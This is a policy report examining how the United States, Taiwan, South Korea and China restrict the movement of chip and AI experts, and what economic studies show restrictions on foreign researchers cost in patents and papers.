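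The United States could still stop some foreign experts from leaving. *Aliens whose departure is deemed prejudicial*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers any foreigner whose scientific training an enemy or "potential enemy" might use to defeat American military operations. As written, the rule would let officials stop Lin, the Chinese chip engineer, from flying home, even if she had a green card. They do not appear to have used it against AI researchers.

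### American staff in Chinese chip factories

The US persons rule, which restricts American support for advanced chipmaking in China, took effect in October 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Americans need a licence for such work even if none of the equipment is American.

American makers of chipmaking machines pulled their support staff out of nearly all the Chinese factories they served, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022). These included factories run by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and by the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* explains that such staff often work at a customer's plant to help fine-tune the manufacturing process. Collins found that laboratories could not learn this kind of skill from papers.

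Nobody knows how much the withdrawal delayed China. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled parts, and the company has since produced more advanced memory. The loss of staff probably hurt most on new lines, where local engineers had not yet learned to run the machines. But restrictions on the machines began in the same month, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of losing staff.

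The rule also made some people choose between their job and their American citizenship. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies. Thubron, in *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, notes that the government exempted administrative and clerical staff, but that some Chinese Americans had reportedly left the industry or had to give up their citizenship to stay in it. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule began, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. An engineer who gives up American citizenship is no longer a US person, so the United States loses the expert and can no longer use the rule to restrict his work.

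In October 2023 BIS revised the restrictions to "refine and better focus" them, as an official put it to Export Compliance Daily. Among other changes, it exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain friendly countries.

### Liang Mong-song's three employers

Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete agreement ran out. TSMC sued him, and Taiwan's courts eventually barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015, when Samsung was already selling chips made with the process he had worked on.

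Liang brought Samsung know-how for making FinFETs, transistors whose raised fin reduces current leakage. Some of it did not belong to TSMC, because he had done his doctorate at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, one of the design's inventors. But *CommonWealth Magazine*, a Taiwanese business magazine, reported that a technical comparison commissioned by TSMC had found Samsung's chips growing more like TSMC's with each generation. Samsung had been behind TSMC, yet it began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips a few months before TSMC mass-produced its equivalent. Liang may have saved Samsung about a year, though the company also had a large research staff.

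Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In December 2020 he wrote a resignation letter but did not go through with resigning. The letter said that in just over three years he and some 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, and that most companies would need more than ten years to do the same. He was in a dispute with the board and had good reason to present his record favourably. SMIC had already aimed in 2015 to make 14-nanometre chips by 2020, so he can't have put it far ahead of its own plan at 14 nanometres. The 7-nanometre process is better evidence of his effect. TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 to 7 nanometres, and SMIC took roughly four under Liang, without the most advanced machines. A company that follows others usually moves faster anyway, so he plausibly saved SMIC two or three years at most.

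### The engineers from ASML

Those machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen nevertheless completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip.

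According to Reuters' sources, copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of them. Many of the engineers were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they had fewer professional ties to hold them back. Some worked under false names. One recruit had led ASML's work on light sources, and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on them in 18 months.

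ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. People close to the Chinese project thought it could make working chips by 2030, five years after its prototype, while outside analysts had expected China to need a decade. If these insiders are right, the recruits could have saved several years, though the project also had parts salvaged from older ASML machines and components from Nikon and Canon. The recruits could not bring the precision optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and the prototype lagged behind mainly because it lacked them.

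The project may also need the ASML veterans less over time. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera above each desk records them. The recordings capture some tacit knowledge in a form that others can study.

ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work. They remain bound by confidentiality agreements, but these are difficult to enforce abroad, and European privacy law limits how far the company can track them. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in a trade-secrets case against a Chinese former engineer. He filed for bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing with government support.

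### Laws in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have the most to lose from such moves, and both have passed laws to address them. In 2022 Taiwan made it a crime to obtain or leak trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for China or another foreign power, with a penalty of 5 to 12 years in prison. The government's list of these technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. People who work on them with substantial government funding also need permission to visit China, and this requirement can last for three years after they leave the job. Since TSMC pays for most of its own research, the travel rule covers fewer chip engineers than one might expect.

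Before the new law, Taiwanese courts punished trade-secret theft unevenly. In 2020 a court sentenced three engineers to between four and a half and six and a half years over the theft of memory-chip secrets from the American company Micron to help a Chinese state-backed firm. An appeals court acquitted one of them in 2022 and cut the other sentences to a year or less. The first prominent case under the new law, which had no obvious connection to China, came in August 2025, when prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process to benefit the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. The prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, 9 and 7 years.

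South Korea's law on industrial technology sets a minimum of three years in prison for leaking a "national core technology" abroad. A newer law raises this to five years for the most strategic technologies. It also lets companies sign agreements that bar designated specialists from joining a foreign competitor. If a company suspects a leak, it can ask the government for those specialists' travel records.

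In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over technology for a newer generation of Samsung memory. They said one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before moving to CXMT, presumably because Samsung would have noticed a download or a photograph. An employee can therefore take a detailed manufacturing process to a competitor without leaving a digital trace, though this researcher apparently needed notes to do it.

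Most of a non-compete agreement's term can pass before a court enforces it. SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival, asked a court to enforce a two-year agreement against a memory designer who had gone to Micron. The court agreed in early 2024 and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of violation, but only about five months of the two years were left.

### China's limits on its AI experts

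China can bar experts from leaving the country. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules, and then told them they could not leave China (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*). In April China blocked the $2 billion sale.

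A regulation that took effect on 15 September makes such bans easier to justify. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the Commerce Ministry and other departments may forbid a citizen to leave the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the regulation last between six months and three years, but this one has no fixed term. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security.

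Lawyers differ on how broadly this applies. Song and Guan (2026), of a Chinese law firm, write that officials need an actual violation and can't ban people from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese trade-security organisation, argues that the regulation supports bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export law. The wording of the technology clause fits Song and Guan's reading better. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration has also told ordinary travellers not to worry.

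Chinese officials already restrict travel by AI specialists whom nobody has accused of anything. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel limits since early 2026. In September officials extended the limits to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even a short trip. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that the extension isn't a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and China has published no list of names, so nobody outside the government knows how many people are affected.

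China's proposed export controls could give officials more violations to cite. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but would not cover giving foreigners access to it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

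Suppose a DeepSeek engineer explains an unpublished training method while interviewing for a job in London, then accepts the job. If the method is on the final list, she may have made an illegal export, and the Commerce Ministry could then bar her from leaving. Song and Guan already advise companies to review such moves in advance and consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer.

### Linwei Ding and California's job market

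The American case against Linwei Ding shows what a democracy can do when somebody takes files. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google material to a personal account. The pages described the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. He told potential investors in his Chinese start-up that he could build a similar system. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. According to the indictment, he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for the next day.

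His January 2026 convictions carry up to 15 years in prison for each count of economic espionage and 10 for each count of trade-secret theft. There is no public evidence that his start-up built the system, so the theft may not have saved China any time. Google's designs might have saved a well-funded Chinese company a lot of engineering work, but the company would still have had to make or buy suitable chips.

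The case against Ding depended on the pages he copied. If he had copied nothing, hidden nothing from Google and gone to work for a Chinese competitor, prosecutors would have had to show that he was using particular secrets from memory. Google could not have used a non-compete agreement to stop him. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extends this to agreements signed in other states. California courts also refuse to bar someone from a new job on the grounds that she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there.

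Frontier laboratories in California therefore rely on pay, shares that employees earn over several years, and confidentiality agreements. Google DeepMind has more options in London. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that it had put some departing staff there on paid leave for up to a year. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by almost two-thirds in a year. After a year's leave, much of what a researcher knew when she left would be out of date.

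A one-year non-compete would also slow down American companies. It might have delayed or prevented the founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI employees. California's ban on non-competes applies equally to a move across San Francisco and a move to Shenzhen, although only the second raises a national security problem. Congress could allow a narrow exception to such bans for jobs with companies in named countries, with the former employer paying the researcher's salary during the wait. These agreements would resemble South Korea's and would be just as hard to enforce once the researcher was in China.

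### What each kind of state can enforce

| | Limits on the next job | Limits on travel | Punishment for taking secrets abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost no non-competes in California; licences for Americans who support advanced chipmaking in China | An old rule allows officials to hold some foreigners | Up to 15 years for each count of economic espionage |
| Taiwan | Paid non-competes of up to two years | Permission to visit China for some government-funded staff | 5 to 12 years for core technologies |
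| South Korea | Agreements that keep designated specialists from foreign competitors | None in general, but companies can ask for travel records | At least 5 years for the most strategic technologies |
| China | Paid non-competes of up to two years | Prior permission for some AI experts and their families; exit bans | More than 5 years in serious cases |

Democracies mostly punish people after a leak and need evidence that would persuade a court, but they can sometimes act earlier. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. Agee had announced what he was doing, whereas an engineer who accepts a job abroad has usually done nothing illegal. A court would probably want much stronger evidence before it let officials stop an American citizen from leaving the country because of what she knows.

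Chinese officials can refuse a researcher's trip without proving that she has taken anything, and controls on her family make it harder for her to go abroad and stay there. Travel restrictions are better suited to tacit knowledge because officials can keep the person in the country without identifying the secret. They also block a lot of harmless travel. A researcher who can't attend a conference in Vancouver can't learn from the people there, and her employer will struggle to sell products abroad if its executives need permission to meet customers.

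China's power to restrict travel also depends on where people are. Officials could stop the founders of Manus from leaving because they had come to Beijing. They have much less power over a Chinese researcher who works in California, especially if her close family lives there too. Bloomberg's report suggests that the limits may push ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Someone who expects to need permission to travel at 35 has a reason to leave at 22, before she knows anything that officials would want to keep in the country, and then to stay away.

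## Measuring what restrictions cost in research and invention

When a rule keeps a foreign researcher out of a laboratory, the laboratory loses whatever she would have discovered there. Nobody can observe that loss directly, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a law, a lottery or a change of policy affected some people but not similar people. They compare the change in the affected group's patents or papers with the change in the other group's. Suppose patents fell by 10 percent in fields that lost foreign scientists and rose by 20 percent in similar fields that did not. Patenting in the affected fields is then 25 percent lower than if they had kept pace (0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75). This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the restriction.

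### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

Congress limited immigration by nationality in 1921 and tightened the limits in 1924. The second law set each country's annual quota at 2 percent of the number of people from that country counted in the 1890 census, which predated most immigration from eastern and southern Europe. The law exempted professors and students, but Moser, Parsa and San (2025) estimate in *Immigration and Innovation* that by 1956 the United States had still missed out on 1,164 scientists born in those regions, most of whom would have come as students. They assume that without the quotas, arrivals from those regions would have kept pace with arrivals from the rest of Europe. The quotas seem to have driven out few people who had already settled, since 95 percent of those settlers stayed for life.

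To measure the effect on invention, the economists took about 41,000 physical scientists from a 1956 directory, matched them to their patents and sorted them into 646 research fields. In 332 of the fields, scientists working in eastern or southern Europe had published before the quotas. After 1924, American scientists produced about 29 percent fewer patents in these fields, relative to the other 314. The drop was 51 percent in fields where most of the earlier researchers had worked in eastern or southern Europe.

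The exposed fields might have declined even without the quotas because they were running out of new ideas. The study tests this with Canada, which did not adopt the quotas, and finds no general decline in the same fields there. This makes that explanation less likely, but the evidence is limited because the directory listed only about 2,600 scientists at Canadian institutions. Canada may also have gained from work that the United States lost, which could hide a decline caused by a lack of new ideas.

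The data are also limited for the years before 1924, because they include only patents by people whom the directory still listed in 1956. The early counts are therefore small and probably cover mostly scientists who were young at the time. The quotas also kept out many labourers. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) find that the resulting scarcity of labour discouraged invention, partly because inventions were worth more to employers with large workforces. If the exposed fields served industries that relied on immigrant labour, some of the shortfall in patents had little to do with the loss of scientists.

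### From a percentage to missing patents

The study's yearly averages are enough to work out roughly how many patents were lost.

| Research fields | Patents a year, 1910–1924 | Patents a year, 1925–1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the quotas | 165 | 847 |
| Other | 188 | 1,784 |

Before the quotas, the exposed fields produced 88 percent as many patents as the other fields. At the same ratio, they would have produced about 1,569 a year afterwards (0.88 times the other fields' 1,784). They produced 847, about 722 fewer a year, or roughly 21,700 fewer over thirty years. Moser and colleagues report nearly the same total, 21,674.

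The 29 percent figure gives a much smaller loss than the simple count does. If 847 patents a year were 71 percent of what the exposed fields would have produced, the full number would have been about 1,193 a year, and the loss over thirty years about 10,400. The estimates differ because the 29 percent comes from a regression that weights every field equally, while the simple count depends mostly on the largest fields. Even with excellent data, the choice of how to weight the fields can double the estimate.

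Inventions the missing scientists would have made themselves account for very little of the loss. The economists put that part at 1,331 patents, or about 2.3 for each of the 568 missing physical scientists. They attribute the rest to Americans, who left the exposed fields or invented less when they stayed. One reason may be that they had fewer people to work with. The United States refused the Hungarian-born mathematician Paul Erdős a re-entry visa in 1954 and did not let him return until 1963. Among his most important collaborations, 60 percent of new co-authors were American before 1954, compared with 24 percent while he was shut out.

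The larger total implies 38 lost patents for every missing scientist, which is a large number to attribute to the absence of colleagues. That total would also include the effects of anything else that held back the same fields after 1924. The figure of 1,331 is a safer estimate of what the country lost, though it is almost certainly too low because scientists learn from each other.

### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

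The United States also gained scientists after 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and many of the chemists among them moved to America. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The comparison runs from 1920 to 1970 and uses records of more than 500,000 inventors, according to Phys.org's *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014).

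The émigrés might have gone into fields that were already growing in America, which would exaggerate their effect. The economists therefore also used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not they later came to the United States, since the Nazis had not chosen whom to dismiss based on American demand for chemistry. This comparison also showed a substantial increase. Most of it came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. Americans already working there did not become more productive.

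The main limit on this result is that it covers a small group of often outstanding people in one science. The Cato Institute's *German Jewish Emigres and US Invention* focuses on chemistry because chemists patent their discoveries. It explains that physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, produced knowledge that was often classified and rarely patented. Frontier AI companies also keep their training recipes secret, so losing a researcher who would have improved one might not show up in any count of patents or papers.

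### H-1B caps and lotteries

Most recent research concerns the H-1B visa. Between 1995 and 2008, Congress raised the annual cap on new visas from 65,000 to 195,000 and then let it fall. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, reasoned that these changes should matter more in cities whose employers relied heavily on the visa, and compared patenting across 281 cities. When the national number of H-1B workers grew by 10 percent, a city's total invention rose by an extra 0.3 to 0.7 percent for each standard deviation increase in its dependence on the visa.

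The increase came mainly from inventors with Indian and Chinese names. Patents by inventors with Anglo-Saxon names barely changed, so the newcomers don't appear to have displaced them. The same pattern was stronger among 77 large companies that together held about a quarter of American patents. But the most dependent cities included technology centres like San Francisco, where patenting might have grown faster in these years under any visa policy. Kerr and Lincoln got similar results when they excluded the most dependent cities or computer patents, and they found no matching pattern in Canada. Those checks help, but the cities are still less comparable than they would be if dependence had been assigned at random.

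Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, had a random draw. For the fiscal years 2006 and 2007, the government accepted H-1B applications until they reached the cap, then held a lottery among those that had arrived on the final day. The economists matched 2,750 firms in these lotteries to their tax and patent records. They counted each firm's "chance wins", the visas it won minus the number it could expect:

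chance wins = w − pn

Here w is the number of visas a firm won, n is the number of applications it submitted, and p is the share of all applications that won. A firm that submits four applications in a lottery that a quarter of applications win should expect one visa. If it wins two, the extra one is a chance win, and the firm differs only by luck from one that also submitted four applications and won none.

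Getting an extra H-1B visa by chance hardly changed how much firms patented. In firms with ten or fewer employees, an extra visa changed patents by an estimated 0.03 percent over the following eight years, and the data rule out a rise of more than about half a percent with 95 percent confidence. Each extra visa also reduced the number of other workers at the firm by about 1.5, although the estimates are imprecise and one H-1B worker may have replaced just one other person. Some of those other workers were probably foreign too.

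This comparison is the cleanest among the H-1B studies, but it measures only effects inside the firms that won the lottery. If an American who didn't get the job invented something at a competitor instead, the country gained an invention that the study would not count. The lottery results are also imprecise for large firms, where most patenting happens. For those firms, Doran and colleagues used less clean comparisons, including one based on changes in the cap, and again found little or no gain.

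### Why the H-1B results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An extra worker can add to a city's inventions without adding to her employer's, as long as the person she replaced finds useful work nearby. Both studies could then be right, and a government deciding how many people to admit should care more about the effect on the city. But Doran and colleagues point out that this benefit would be weaker than the one employers usually claim, which is that H-1B workers have skills employers can't find elsewhere.

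The studies also cover different periods. Kerr and Lincoln's data include the technology boom and the large increases in the cap around 2000. When Doran and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data from 2003 onwards, extra visas seemed to raise patenting, but the effect disappeared once they allowed firms that started out different to follow different trends. They caution that this may not be true of other studies. Still, it suggests that some of the gain in the earlier research came from places and firms where patenting was already rising.

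The kind of worker matters most for AI. The largest group of H-1B applications was for "systems analysis and programming", where pay was closer to that of computer support staff than of software engineers. One more person in such a job would probably not produce many patents at any firm. Start-ups may be an exception, since other research has found that those with better luck in the lottery later patented more.

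A researcher who can design a frontier training run is more like the émigré chemists than the typical winner of the 2006 lottery. The loss from excluding her depends mainly on whether her employer can find someone as good. The lottery result suggests that employers usually can for routine programming. They probably can't replace one of the few hundred people who know how to train the best models, at least not quickly, but none of these studies tested that.

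In the long run, a country could replace excluded foreigners by training more of its own people. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute think tank, Simon (2026) argues that closing American research to Chinese talent would require major new spending on graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and laboratories. Simon sees limited evidence that the United States is making this investment. The brief argues for openness and does not estimate the cost.

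### Jobs that move abroad

A company that can't bring an engineer to California may employ her abroad. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries. For every visa rejection, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, while the most international companies hired 0.9, or nearly one for each engineer they couldn't bring in. The new jobs were mostly in China, India and Canada, and research-intensive work moved the most.

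Glennon's comparison relies on the 2004 drop in the H-1B cap. *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that firms that depended on H-1B workers then increased their employment abroad 27 percent more than less dependent firms did. The main doubt about the result is that firms that hired many foreign engineers may have been planning to expand abroad anyway. The comparison also counts jobs, so it can't show how much research the United States lost or whether the people abroad were as productive as they would have been in America.

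This result is more worrying to a security official than the lost patents. Suppose the government refuses visas to 100 Chinese engineers, and their would-be employers hire 40 people abroad, some of them in Shanghai. The Shanghai employees need technical information to do their jobs, and they and their colleagues are under Chinese law. Export controls still apply to what the company sends them, but an inspector in California can't visit their office. A frontier laboratory would more likely expand in London or Zurich, where the risk of leaks is lower but the know-how still builds up outside the United States.

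### The China Initiative

Governments can also reduce research by making scientists afraid to work with foreigners, even without refusing anyone entry. In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) counts 148 individuals charged under it.

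The Wire China cites an *MIT Technology Review* investigation which found that prosecutors had indicted about 20 US-based academics in the first three years and formally accused only one of stealing secrets. The academics were usually charged with grant fraud, filing false tax returns or failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. Universities and funding agencies have good reason to want such ties disclosed, since a professor with a secret second employer may have obligations to it, but hiding a grant is a different offence from passing on technology.

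Several prominent prosecutions failed. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Knoxville, Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. The jury could not agree, and a judge later acquitted him. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement about his ties to China. They dropped the case in January 2022, admitting they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). The case against Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, also failed, but by then he had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and members of his church to pay his lawyers, Freedom House reports. The best-known person convicted was the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent.

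Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review lasting several months. He said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China (WorldECR, 2022). He also promised to keep prosecuting Chinese espionage. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early.

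That criticism is fair for the university cases, which were a small part of the total. But it doesn't show that universities leaked nothing, because prosecutors can charge only what they detect and can prove.

### Effects on American and Chinese research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, began its own inquiries in August 2018, asking universities to look for scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China.

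Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the effect on a much larger group, most of whom nobody had investigated. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1 percent fewer papers than expected from the comparison group's output. They had been averaging about six papers a year, so each lost about one paper every eight years. Citations to their work fell by 10.1 percent.

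The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators. Covid is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it disrupted work with China more than with most countries. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because they would fall if Chinese scientists stopped citing their former American partners, even if the papers were as good as before.

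*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 percent and its papers in top journals by about 9 percent. Researchers in that group found new co-authors outside the United States, but these were less accomplished on average.

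For China as a whole, the economists roughly estimate that without the loss of American co-authors, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The total number of Chinese papers would have been only about 4 percent higher. The top-journal figure is the less reliable of their results, because it attributes the whole fall in joint papers after 2018 to policy, although Covid closed China's borders in the same period. It also assumes that losing an American co-author usually means losing the entire paper. Another study with a similar design found considerably smaller effects on Chinese researchers. The "China Initiative" in the title stands for everything the government did that year, including the NIH inquiries, so neither study can isolate the effect of the prosecutions.

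Some officials would count China's loss as a success. The effect per scientist was about the same in both countries, but in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American collaborators, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. If the aim was to slow Chinese science relative to American science, the policy may have worked slightly. But both countries lost research they would otherwise have published, and China's output in top journals kept growing.

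### Recent work and the AI gap

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), finds a similar pattern in critical technologies, where joint work between the two countries peaked in 2019 and has fallen since. The United States is still China's largest research partner. ASPI attributes the decline to policies such as the China Initiative, but the timing fits that explanation only slightly better than it fits Covid as the cause.

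In an experiment reported in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked American policymakers and scientists to judge research proposals that were identical except that a key partner worked in either China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the Chinese version and more likely to attach conditions. Because the proposals were otherwise identical, the partner's country must explain the difference, which was much the same across scientific fields and also appeared among Asian scientists. However, the study measures what people say about hypothetical projects, and some respondents may have had sensible security reasons for their answers.

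Applying these numbers to a frontier AI laboratory takes some guesswork. The life scientists whom Jia and colleagues studied publish their results, and their Chinese partners were mostly at universities. A laboratory that lost its Chinese staff would lose people who work together every day on unpublished methods. The laboratory could measure the damage better than an outside economist. For example, it could compare how long similar experiments took before and after the loss, in teams with many foreign members and teams with few. The June 2026 order against Anthropic created such a comparison by accident, but 18 days is too short to show much.

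### The value of leaks prevented

None of these studies measures whether restrictions achieve their purpose of preventing leaks. They track patents, papers, citations and jobs, which don't change when a secret stays secret. Leaks themselves would be hard to measure, because successful ones are mostly hidden. A fall in prosecutions after a restriction could mean that fewer people were stealing technology or that investigators were catching fewer of them. The decline in Chinese research isn't evidence of prevented leaks either, because the lost papers were joint work that the researchers would have published for anyone to read.

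The studies can still show how valuable the prevented leaks would have to be to justify the loss of research and invention. The 1920s quotas had nothing to do with espionage, but if one in 100 of the 568 missing physical scientists would have passed important secrets to a foreign government, the quotas stopped five or six leaks. Each leak would have to be worth more than about 230 patents if we count only the 1,331 that the missing scientists would have produced themselves, or about 3,800 if we count all 21,674 lost patents. The plutonium bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave to the Soviet Union might have been worth more than 3,800 patents, but most industrial secrets would be worth fewer than 230.

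## Measuring whether researchers leave or stay away

A country can lose foreign researchers because they leave or because they never come. People who leave are easier to count, since their papers and CVs show a new employer. A student who chooses Toronto over Stanford may not appear in American records. Two accurate studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the United States is losing its AI talent if they count different groups.

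### Where leading AI researchers come from

International students earn about 60 percent of American doctorates in computer science and engineering, according to CSET. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens make up nearly half of the graduates from "AI-relevant" doctoral programmes. The figures cover different fields and years, so they don't necessarily conflict.

For researchers already at work, commentators mostly quote the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo samples authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and treats them as about the top fifth of the field. It defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they took their first degree. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) used data from the 2019 conference and found that scientists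 with foreign first degrees produced two-thirds of the top-tier papers at American institutions.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. Two newer counts reach 2025. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* summarises a Carnegie China study, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports *The Economist*'s count of NeurIPS researchers. The table gives shares of leading AI researchers worldwide.

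| Year and count | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022, Carnegie China | No figure | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie China | No figure | 41% | 34% |
| 2025, *The Economist* | About 50% | About 37% | No figure |

The American share has fallen a long way, but this doesn't show that people left. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, American institutions had about a third more authors in 2022 than in 2019, while the number at Chinese institutions grew much faster.

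The counts are also more informative about universities than about frontier laboratories. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities top Carnegie China's ranking of where elite researchers work. Nearly half of the researchers in China are still students, compared with about 30 percent in the West, according to City AM. Leading American companies keep much of their best work secret, so some of their strongest staff never appear at a conference.

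### Figures that commentators mix up

One number from the tracker causes particular trouble. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives it correctly: in 2022, 38 percent of the top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. The matching figure for 2019 was 27 percent, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

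A website labelled version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* gives the Chinese-educated share of researchers worldwide in 2024 as 38 percent, "up from 29%". This conflicts with MacroPolo's worldwide figure of 47 percent for 2022. The website also says that 11 percent of Chinese-educated researchers stay in China, down from 16 percent in 2019, but MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34 percent. Eleven percent was the share of all top researchers who worked at Chinese institutions in 2019, so the website may be presenting old numbers under new headings.

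Smaller differences come from definitions. Sheehan and Zhuang give 37 percent where MacroPolo gives 34, probably because they count people by employer and MacroPolo counted them by where they lived. An engineer in Alibaba's California office would count as being in China by employer but in the United States by residence. Estimates from before the tracker also differ, because MacroPolo (2019) started with Chinese surnames and checked a random sample of 69 authors.

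None of these figures measures how many people a nationality rule would affect. A researcher who studied at Tsinghua and has had a green card for ten years counts as Chinese in the tracker but is a US person under export law.

### How many graduates stay

Roughly three-quarters of foreigners who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States still live there five years later, and the share is similar over longer periods. CSET found that about 77 percent of the more than 178,000 who graduated between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in February 2017. The rate was at least 73 percent for every graduating class since 2004.

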